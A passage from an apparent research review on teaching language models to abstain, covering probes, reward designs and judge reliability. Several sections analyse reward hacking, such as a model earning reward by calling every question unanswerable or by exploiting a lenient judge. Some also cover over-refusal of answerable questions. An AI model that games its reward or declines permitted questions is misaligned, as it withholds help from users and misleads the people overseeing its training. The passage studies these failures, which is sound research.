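*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Benedikt Wagner, July 2026) made that comparison in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. (The philosopher who wrote about agnosticism is a different Wagner.) The paper used SelfAware, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions include philosophical puzzles, matters of taste and topics without scientific consensus. Most models received 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, and they answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable ones correctly.

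For each question, he recorded two measures of output confidence: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. He then trained one classifier on these measures and another of the same type on the hidden states. The table gives both classifiers' AUROCs for two tasks, separating right answers from wrong ones and answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

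| Model | Confidence: right or wrong | Confidence: answerable or not | Hidden state: right or wrong | Hidden state: answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poor at detecting unanswerable questions, and larger models were no better at detecting them. The hidden states identified unanswerable questions nearly perfectly and, in the larger models, also predicted correctness well.

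The average scores for Gemma 2 2B show why one score isn't enough. Both are in standardized units.

| Score | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Hidden-state answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Gemma was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on the ones it got wrong. The hidden-state score was almost the same for questions it answered wrongly and correctly, but very different for unanswerable ones. The other models showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5 3B was slightly more confident on unanswerable questions than on the ones it got wrong, the reverse of what the single-score theory predicts.

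The training labels might have produced this pattern, because the probe learned to treat all answerable questions alike. Wagner therefore trained another version of the probe without the answerable questions that the model got wrong. This version still separated those wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but its AUROC for separating them from correctly answered questions was only 0.60 to 0.70.

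### Controls that shrink the claim

A classifier that counted the words in each question, without using a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware. The benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions differ in source and vocabulary, so a probe could do well just by recognizing philosophical-sounding questions. Such a probe would also pass the check on training labels, because the factual questions that a model gets wrong are probably worded much like the ones it gets right.

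Wagner acknowledged this problem and repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions people posted on Reddit. About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false premise. He used 500 of these and 500 ordinary ones, all from the same forum, so vocabulary is much less useful for telling them apart. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
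| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | Not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference of averages | Not reported | 0.74–0.78 |

On CREPE, the hidden signal still beat word counts and asking the model directly, but by much less than the SelfAware scores suggest. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it wrongly ranks one in four pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes trained on SelfAware reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the two benchmarks seem to share some signal beyond vocabulary.

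CREPE also tests for false premises, not underdetermined questions. The passages Slobodkin and Lavi used are closer to underdetermination because they lack the information needed to answer. The best next experiment would probably be to run Wagner's three-way comparison on such passages, with closely matched wording.

Information that a probe finds is sometimes also available in the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said "yes" every time, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model's threshold for answering "no"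 was much too high, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A misplaced threshold can't explain Wagner's low scores for direct questions, because he also measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, using the model's probability of saying "yes" or "no". But direct questions sometimes did almost as well as the trained probe. On CREPE, asking Gemma about the premise scored 0.66, and the probe scored 0.70.

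### Checking premises with the help of a probe

Wagner also tested whether the probe could improve a model's replies. He gave 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 sound ones to Llama 3.1 8B, none of which he had used to train the probe. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When he told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly denied that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic.

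The fix was to use the premise-checking prompt only when the probe gave a question a low answerability score, which happened for 35% of questions.

| Policy | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check premises | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Check a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
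| Check the 35% the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner describes the Llama result as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. But precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, and that rose from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of questions had false premises, as in the full CREPE test set, precision would rise from about 30% to only 50%. With the probe, the model also missed more false premises than when it checked every question. The Qwen result is still striking, because with the prompt alone Qwen could not tell the two kinds of question apart.

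### Separate limits for two kinds of mistake

Chow's rule uses a single threshold, while Wagner proposes two, so that the model answers only if its answerability score is at least τ_A and its confidence score is at least τ_C. He also sets two limits. In the main experiment, the model may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions. Of the answerable questions that it would get wrong, it may answer at most 50% instead of declining, so the rule must hold back at least half of the wrong answers that the model would otherwise have given.

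He chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked them on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, none of 41 unanswerable questions passed both thresholds. The upper bound on the true rate is about 7%, since a rate that high would still produce no failures in 41 questions about 5% of the time (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). That is well inside the limit. Three of 18 wrong answers also passed both, which gives an upper bound of 38%.

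On a third set of questions, he counted how many of Llama's 16 correct answers each rule let through. All four rules in the table had met both limits.

| Rule | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5 of 16 |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 of 16 |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 |
| One score that combines both signals | 13 of 16 |

Unanswerable questions and wrong answers overlap in confidence scores, so a confidence threshold has to be very high to exclude unanswerable questions, and a high threshold also excludes many correct answers. Using both the answerability and confidence signals helps, but these results don't show that they need separate thresholds, since the combined score did slightly better. Separate thresholds do, however, give a reason for declining to answer. If a question fails the answerability threshold, the model could say "cannot be determined",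 and if it fails only the confidence threshold, the model should admit low confidence.

The rule with two thresholds also met both limits on Qwen2.5 14B, keeping 8 of 17 correct answers, but failed on the other three models. These results are all fragile because the samples are small. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, Llama met the limits 68 times and Gemma 18 times.

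### One signal or several

Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, and models may represent those reasons differently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. To limit the effect of wording, it uses matched pairs, such as a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question without the year.

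In Qwen3 4B, the directions for ambiguous questions and invented things were mostly distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With the wording matched, ambiguous and clear questions were harder to separate than the other pairs, which is another sign that vocabulary may inflate results on ordinary benchmarks.

Itai and colleagues treat the invented things as gaps in the model's knowledge, but nobody could name the author of a novel that doesn't exist, so their comparison doesn't cleanly separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Their steering also made the model decline more of the answerable questions. Because the directions overlap, pushing against the one for refusing harmful requests also led the model, in one example, to invent an actress for a film role it had previously failed to recognize.

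In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and found that the benefit depended on why a question had no answer. They counted a pair of questions as correct only if the model answered the solvable version and declined the other. When the question didn't fit the picture, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the only problem was that the right answer was missing from the options, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting low-confidence answers gave a score of 41.3%.

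### Images, large models and expert questions

Wagner tested only text. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) looked for an answerability signal in models that read images, after removing questions whose wording gave the label away. Probes given only the question or only the image did no better than chance on its benchmark. But at one layer of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the hidden state for the question and image together separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of about 0.90. This is better evidence than the 0.99 on SelfAware, because vocabulary alone can't explain it. The study didn't separate wrong answers from right ones, though, so low confidence might explain part of the signal.

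Nobody has published Wagner's comparison for the strongest current models, and outsiders can't run it on models whose hidden states are private. The advantage of probes may shrink as models grow. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the probe's lead over the model's own output scores fell from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion, though probes for answerability may not follow the same trend.

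The largest gap in the evidence concerns questions that only an expert would recognize as underdetermined. The closest evidence is from *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which found that clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical question produce separable hidden states in Qwen2.5 7B. The mushroom photographed from above is a harder case because the question is clear and the picture looks adequate. A model that has learned nothing about *Galerina* has no basis for representing the photograph as insufficient. On such questions, the answerability signal would depend on the same knowledge as the answer, so the two might fail together more often than they did on SelfAware.

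## Rewarding models for saying that a question cannot be answered

Models often answer a question even when they have some internal signal that it is unanswerable, or when they mention in their reasoning that information is missing. Whether they answer anyway depends partly on which replies training rewarded.

### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this with students bluffing in exams. It describes a hypothetical Model A that always admits uncertainty and never makes things up, and a similar Model B that guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B would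 score higher on most benchmarks, so developers who select models by score would pick it.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true, but it would score zero on a test that accepts only an exact date.

Errors like these begin before any exam-style scoring, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but not if the scoring treats declining as a failure.

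The argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The 2025 paper recommends changing how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, because adding a few tests for made-up answers wouldn't outweigh those benchmarks. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

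This penalizes bad guesses. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that some real questions are inherently unanswerable, and scoring every expression of uncertainty as zero doesn't teach a model which questions those are.

### Why a neutral score for abstaining is not enough

Let u be the model's probability that a question is underdetermined, and p its chance of answering correctly if the question is not. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and any abstention 0. A definite answer to an underdetermined question counts as wrong, so the chance of being right is (1 − u)p. The expected reward for answering is therefore

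(1 − u)p − [1 − (1 − u)p] = 2(1 − u)p − 1.

For the shipping bill with the unrecorded handling fee, the model might assign a 0.9 probability that the bill is incomplete (u = 0.9) and have a 0.9 chance of doing the sum correctly if the bill were complete (p = 0.9). The expected reward for answering is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.82. For a very hard competition problem that almost certainly has an answer, with u = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the expected reward for answering is 2 × 0.95 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.81.

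The reward correctly trains the model to abstain in both cases. But "the handling fee is missing" and "I can't solve this" both earn 0 on either question, so the reward doesn't train the model to say the right one for each question.

A larger penalty for wrong answers doesn't help. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering is better than abstaining when (1 − u)p is above k/(1 + k). This is Chow's rule again, which depends only on the product (1 − u)p. Training a model to state calibrated confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does with a proper scoring rule, leaves the same ambiguity if the model reports only its confidence in the answer. That confidence would be about 9% for the bill and 9.5% for the competition problem.

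### Adding a reward for a true verdict

Suppose the model can also reply "cannot be determined", which earns 1 when true and −1 when false. If this reply is true with probability u, its expected reward is u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1. "I don't know" still earns 0.

| Reply | Incomplete bill (u = 0.9, p = 0.9) | Hard problem (u = 0.05, p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A definite answer | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
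| "Cannot be determined" | +0.80 | −0.90 |

The verdict is now best when u is above 0.5, a definite answer is best when (1 − u)p is above 0.5, and "I don't know" is best otherwise. A developer who wants the model to be more cautious about giving the verdict can raise the penalty for a false verdict. With a penalty of 3, for example, the verdict is better than "I don't know" only when u is above 0.75.

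The neutral reply is still necessary. Without it, the model would have to either guess or call the question defective, and on a solvable but very hard problem, the false verdict would have the higher expected reward. If u is 0.05 and p is 0.02, the expected reward is −0.96 for guessing and −0.90 for the verdict. This would teach the model to call a question defective when it can't solve it, an error that some reasoning models may already make.

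A model can also exploit the new reward by saying "cannot be determined" to every question. Suppose it can't tell underdetermined questions from others, and 60% of the training questions are underdetermined. Always saying "cannot be determined" then earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per question. Always saying "I don't know" earns 0, and always answering earns −0.28 even if the model solves 90% of the solvable questions. If only 30% of the questions are underdetermined, always saying "cannot be determined" earns −0.4, and always answering with the same 90% success rate earns 0.26.

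A model that calls every question unanswerable earns a positive average reward once more than half the questions are underdetermined. If it has no neutral reply available, this strategy can beat always answering at a much lower share, p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of solvable questions the model solves. For a model that solves half of them, the threshold is one third. Training on hard problems therefore makes it easier for the model to gain reward this way without learning anything.

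### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested the simple scheme with three rewards. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a value r that the researchers varied. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on about 8,000 questions. The table covers multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know", which the researchers added.

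Abstaining should give a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2, the threshold shown in the second column. The other columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| r | Break-even chance | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
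| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Expected reward explains much of this. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing on average, and neither model abstained. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an option. At that accuracy, always answering earns −0.06 per question, while always abstaining at r = 0.3 earns 0.3, and Granite ended up abstaining on every question. Qwen3 started at 67.5%, so always answering would earn 0.35. It earned more than it would have by always answering or always abstaining because it abstained on only some questions, and 82% of the answers it still gave were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences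 in the table mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward failed for a different reason, which is that training can't reinforce a reply that the model never writes. Granite was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as were the models in most of the studies here. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of these problems, which would be about 20 times in 64,000 replies, and after training at r = −0.25 it never did.

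Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on example replies, with 30% of them randomly replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining (r = −0.5), the model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 39%. Random replacement teaches a model to use the phrase but not when to use it. Under the study's scoring, this model averaged −0.1 per problem, while the one that never abstained got 66% right and averaged 0.32.

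All these questions had answers, so the experiment could only teach models to admit low confidence. To train models on questions that the evidence does not settle, researchers must know which questions those are. They usually create such questions by removing information from solvable problems.

### Paying for the right reason

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for naming what is missing from an unanswerable question. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 example replies that DeepSeek-V3 wrote on subjects from mathematics to medicine. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. For those, the model had to reply "I don't know" and then explain what was missing.

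On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know", another 0.7 for a correct explanation, and 0 for a definite answer. On a solvable problem, it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for saying "I don't know". It also earns a fixed bonus for replying in the required format.

If the model would name the gap correctly, the expected reward is 2u − 1 for abstaining and (1 − u)p for answering. With p = 0.5, abstaining is then better when u is above 0.60. If the model would give the wrong explanation, abstaining is better only when u is above 0.83. The reward therefore encourages the model to abstain at a lower u when it can say what is missing.

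But the scheme leaves the model no suitable response to a solvable problem that it can't solve. On the hard competition problem, guessing earns 0.095 on average and abstaining earns −0.90 at best. The scheme treats "I don't know" as a claim that the answer cannot be determined, so a model that maximizes its reward will present a guess as its answer whenever it thinks an answer exists but can't find it.

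The table shows how often each model said "I don't know" on the researchers' test, Abstain-Test. Each model's ratio is its rate on unanswerable questions divided by its rate on answerable ones, so it works like a likelihood ratio.

| Model | Declined unanswerable | Declined answerable | Ratio | Declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
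| With five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 2.6 | 44.4% |
| Example replies only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 3.0 | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 3.3 | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for false abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 2.3 | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1, no reward for the explanation | 64.5% | 17.2% | 3.8 | 50.2% |
| Abstain-R1, no example replies | 65.1% | 12.5% | 5.2 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 10.9% | 5.4 | 50.1% |
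| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 6.1 | 46.5% |

The original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, and training reversed this. Abstain-R1 also declined more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek models. But it declined about a fifth of the answerable ones, so its "I don't know" is weaker evidence that a question has no answer. Without the penalty for false abstention, the model declined answerable questions much more often, and its accuracy on them fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

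The extra reward of 0.7 for a correct explanation seems to have had little effect. When the model rightly declined to answer, it named the gap 81% of the time with the extra reward and 78% without it. Leaving out the example replies reduced the rate to 13%. The model therefore got most of its skill at explaining from imitating DeepSeek-V3, and reinforcement learning mainly made it use that skill more often.

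Training on unanswerable questions also lowers accuracy on answerable ones. A version trained without unanswerable questions during reinforcement learning answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, about ten percentage points more than Abstain-R1, but it declined to answer only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

### Removing a premise and grading the reply

Tong and colleagues grade replies on a finer scale. Their method, ACA-RL (short for Ask-Condition-Abstain Reinforcement Learning), also includes a procedure for making incomplete problems in large numbers:

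1. A language model splits a solvable problem into background, conditions and question, then draws the solution as a graph that shows which conditions each step depends on.
2. The procedure picks a condition on the path to the answer and removes or changes it.
3. The model rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and another check discards it if it still has a unique answer.

In one original problem, a contest has ten questions, and a right answer gains 5 points while a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version specifies only that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. She could still have got seven right, but she could also have got nine right if a right answer gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 7. Using the graph ensures that the missing condition is needed to find the answer, whereas deleting a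 random sentence might remove something irrelevant.

Other changes are subtler. One problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for every positive integer, and asks for [11]. The altered version defines [n] only for numbers below 10, which leaves [11] undefined. Models tend to apply the original definition anyway.

The procedure produced 120,000 incomplete problems. Human experts checked 556 candidates and found that 94.4% of those the automatic check had accepted as unanswerable really were. If the training problems were similar, several thousand of them still had answers, and a model that solved one would have been penalized as if it had made up an answer.

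A judge model sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five categories:

| Reply to the incomplete shipping bill | Reward in training | Score in testing |
|---|---|---|
| "What was the handling fee?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| "93 + h/5 pounds, where h is the handling fee" | 0.6 | 75 |
| "The bill doesn't give enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| "100 pounds, assuming a handling fee of 35" | −0.3 | 25 |
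| "100 pounds" | −1.0 | 0 |

About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. The researchers compared ACA-RL with training on complete problems only, and with refusal training, which used the same incomplete problems but rewarded only "I don't know". They tested the models on their Missing-Premise Benchmark, a set of 274 incomplete problems that people had verified, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that have answers.

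| Model | Training | Missing-premise score | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Complete problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| | Refusal training | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| | ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | Complete problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% |
| | Refusal training | 49.4 | 89.7% |
| | ACA-RL | 57.2 | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete problems only | 6.2 | 84.2% |
| | Refusal training | 51.3 | 83.3% |
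| | ACA-RL | 53.6 | 81.4% |

ACA-RL scored higher in all three comparisons on incomplete problems, but a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 50. Qwen3 8B's 51.7 could come from declining 93% of the problems and giving a formula for the other 7%, or from a mixture of good questions and invented answers, and the average doesn't show which. Tong and colleagues report that abstention appeared early in training and that formulas and questions increased more slowly, so longer training might widen the gap.

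The low scores after training on complete problems partly reflect the scoring scale. On another set of unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B scored only 8.8 after this training. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it declined to answer 74% of the problems. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to decline but didn't use it without being prompted.

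In shorter training runs, as the share of incomplete problems increased from 10% to 30% and then 50%, the missing-premise score rose from 28.3 to 43.8 and then 53.2, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 90.1% and then 82.1%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the runs with more incomplete problems also gave the model fewer complete ones to learn from.

### Judging before solving

Judge-Then-Solve, the method from Gu and colleagues, requires the model to label a problem "answerable" or "unanswerable" before trying to solve it. The model first lists the information given and checks whether anything is missing. If it labels the problem "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the model has to detect that the total number of slices is missing.

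The researchers taught the format with 1,091 example replies, then used GRPO with a reward made of four parts:

- The model earns 1 for following the format.
- It earns 1 if its final reply matches its judgment.
- It earns 1 for abstaining on an incomplete problem or solving a complete one, loses 1 for abstaining on a complete one, and gets 0 for a wrong answer to either kind.
- When the model fails, a bonus or penalty of at most 0.1 favors shorter replies to incomplete problems and longer ones to complete problems.

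The model can earn the first two parts of the reward whichever judgment it makes, so what it learns depends mostly on the third. The third part gives the same rewards as Abstain-R1 does when a reply correctly names the gap, and these rewards also favor guessing on hard but solvable problems.

After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.5% of incomplete problems and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 72.4%, up from about a fifth for each. Once a model detects a gap, the format makes abstaining almost automatic, because a model that writes "unanswerable" must then stop. The detection rate is therefore more informative. For DeepSeek it rose to 88.7% after training, compared with 56.5% when the researchers only prompted the original model to check first. For Qwen3 it was nearly the same with training (72.9%) as with prompting (72.8%).

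The models also became more likely to decline complete problems. DeepSeek declined 7.6% of them and Qwen3 5.3%, whereas neither had declined any before training. Most questions that people ask may be answerable, so even these low rates could produce more wrong abstentions than right ones. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were incomplete, DeepSeek would rightly abstain on about 44 and wrongly abstain on about 72. Gu and colleagues argue that the extra abstentions are worth accepting where unsupported answers are dangerous, as in medicine. That seems reasonable if someone follows up on each abstention, since a wrong one could otherwise lead to a missed diagnosis.

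Training on incomplete problems doesn't have to damage reasoning on difficult ones. When the researchers used only the third part of the reward, with no required judgment, the models did slightly better on 450 hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Qwen3 solved about two more problems and DeepSeek about five more, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

### Rewarding the right kind of uncertainty

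Ren and colleagues come closest to the scheme that treats "this question cannot be answered" and "I don't know" as separate responses. The model either answers or replies "data uncertain" or "model uncertain", as in their UA-Bench tests. A correct answer or correct label earns 1, an incorrect "model uncertain" earns 0, and every other mistake earns −1.

The 5,000 training items all came from mathematics problems with known answers. GPT-5 mini rewrote 554 of them to remove essential information and 1,594 to make them extremely hard. The researchers kept the other 2,852 as answerable problems. Another model checked whether each rewritten problem had a unique answer.

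Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the thinking version of Qwen3-8B this way. The table shows F1 scores for the two labels before and after training.

| Model and task | Data uncertain | Model uncertain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.6% → 68.5% | 23.3% → 53.5% | 72.3% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, knowledge | 67.6% → 69.0% | 7.6% → 20.7% | 6.1% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 47.4% → 66.2% | 18.7% → 60.8% | 77.7% → 77.9% |
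| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 60.8% → 71.2% | 35.6% → 54.1% | 5.3% → 5.8% |

The models became much better at saying when a problem was beyond their ability, without losing accuracy. One test problem asks for the number of ways to place 2,500 kings on a 100-by-100 chessboard under certain conditions. Before training, the model couldn't solve it and said that the problem was defective. After training, it still couldn't solve the problem but correctly said that the problem was beyond its ability. Reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone instead lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores to 21.4% for data uncertainty and 13.3% for model uncertainty.

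The new scores are still modest. A model that answered no questions and chose between the labels by tossing a coin would score 50% on both, though its accuracy would be zero.

The training labels were also a poor match for model uncertainty, because the 1,594 hard problems were labeled "model uncertain" whether or not the model could solve them. GPT-5 mini wrote the problems without solutions, so a model that solved one would apparently have lost a point.

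A model that couldn't distinguish the three kinds of item at all would earn at least 0.2 per question by always replying "model uncertain", while a perfect solver that answered everything would earn about 0.14. The trained models didn't always give that reply, so they could evidently recognize many of the original problems. They may have recognized them partly by style, because the instructions for making problems harder suggested enormous number ranges and strict decimal precision. The models also improved on knowledge questions, which have neither feature, and this is evidence that they learned more than to recognize style.

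### Judges that can be fooled

Several of these rewards depend on how another language model grades the reply. During training, Liang and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether an explanation matched the reference, and they later compared its judgments with those of a stronger model, o4-mini. On 174 explanations of mathematics problems, the small judge accepted only 59 of the 153 that o4-mini marked correct, and 2 of the 21 that o4-mini marked wrong.

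If o4-mini was right, correct explanations earned on average about 0.27 out of a possible extra 0.7, and wrong ones about 0.07. The advantage of a correct explanation was therefore about 0.2 instead of the intended 0.7, which may be why removing this part of the reward made so little difference. A strict judge is at least hard to exploit, but in the comparison across all subjects, the same judge accepted 62 of the 179 explanations that o4-mini rejected. Training with it outside mathematics could therefore reward vague explanations that merely sound right.

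Tong and colleagues used the same five categories for training and testing, with GPT models as judges for both, and they acknowledge that the gains should be checked with other scoring methods. Human experts agreed with the judge on about 98% of sampled replies from GPT-5 and 95% from a large Qwen3 model. But neither model had been trained with this judge. A model trained for hundreds of steps on the judge's rewards is more likely to have learned to give replies that the judge wrongly scores as good.

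The judge in Judge-Then-Solve has less to decide, since the training data already specify which problems are incomplete. But its instructions count a formula with variables as an answer, so the reply "93 + h/5 pounds" earns no task reward, whereas it earns 0.6 under ACA-RL. Ren and colleagues avoid this kind of judgment by using a simple program to read the label. A plausible explanation can't affect the program's result, but the program also doesn't check whether the model's reason is correct.

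### From mathematics to photographs

Mathematics is convenient for this training because researchers can delete a number from a problem and know that it can no longer be solved. But models can easily learn to check whether every quantity in the calculation has a value, and that check doesn't help with the mushroom photographed from above, because nothing in the photo marks the spores as missing. Recognizing that gap takes knowledge of *Galerina*, and rewarding a model for saying that the question cannot be answered teaches it this only if the training examples contain that knowledge.

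Some evidence suggests that the training transfers beyond mathematics. The UA-Bench tests include knowledge questions, and the averages for Judge-Then-Solve include history, science and medical diagnosis, although its training data were mainly mathematical. After Abstain-R1's training, Qwen2.5 3B declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, up from 30.0%, while false abstentions rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. About four-fifths of that gain came from questions about people and other entities. On specialized questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, the trained model declined 45.5% of the unanswerable questions and 38.9% of the answerable ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

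Using these rewards in an expert field would require experts to label the evidence. Mycologists would have to judge which photographs are sufficient, for what level of detail and at what standard of proof, and they would sometimes disagree. Random errors in the labels would weaken the reward without reversing it. If 10% of the labels were wrong in each direction, the expected reward for the verdict would shrink from 2u − 1 to 0.8(2u − 1), which is still positive only when u is above 0.5. A consistent bias would be worse, because the model would learn it. If the experts were too cautious about photographs of brown mushrooms, the model would learn to call a photograph insufficient because the mushroom is brown. Matched pairs of photographs, alike except for the decisive feature, would make such shortcuts less useful in both training and tests.

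### Asking when nobody knows the answer

ACA-RL gives its highest reward, 1.0, for asking the user for the missing premise. This makes sense for the shipping bill, because someone can probably look up the handling fee. But if the mushroom has been destroyed and only the photograph remains, nobody can answer a question about its spores. A model that asks anyway would still receive 1.0, while one that correctly explains that the species can no longer be determined would receive 0.3.

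This problem never shows up in training because each exchange ends after the model's first reply. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't teach a model to obtain the missing premise or continue the conversation. The reward also depends only on the category of the reply, so a model gets the same reward for asking a question the user can easily answer as for asking one that would take a week of research.

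In a longer exchange, the reward could depend on whether the user's reply to the model's question settles the matter. Suppose a question earns 1 if the reply does so and −0.2 if it doesn't, while a correct "cannot be determined" verdict earns 0.3. If a is the chance of a useful reply, the expected reward for asking is 1.2a − 0.2, which exceeds 0.3 only when a is above about 0.42. The model would then have a reason to ask about the handling fee but not about the spores of the shredded mushroom. It would also have to estimate what the user is able to find out, which none of these studies trained a model to do.

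## Training confidence to follow the evidence

In another approach, researchers train the model to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly from the evidence it has, instead of rewarding it for replying "cannot be determined." For the shipping bill with the unrecorded handling fee, this estimate should be close to 0. Once someone supplies the fee, the estimate should rise to about the model's usual success rate on such problems. A system could then answer when the estimate is high and look for more evidence when it is low.

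### Scoring a stated probability

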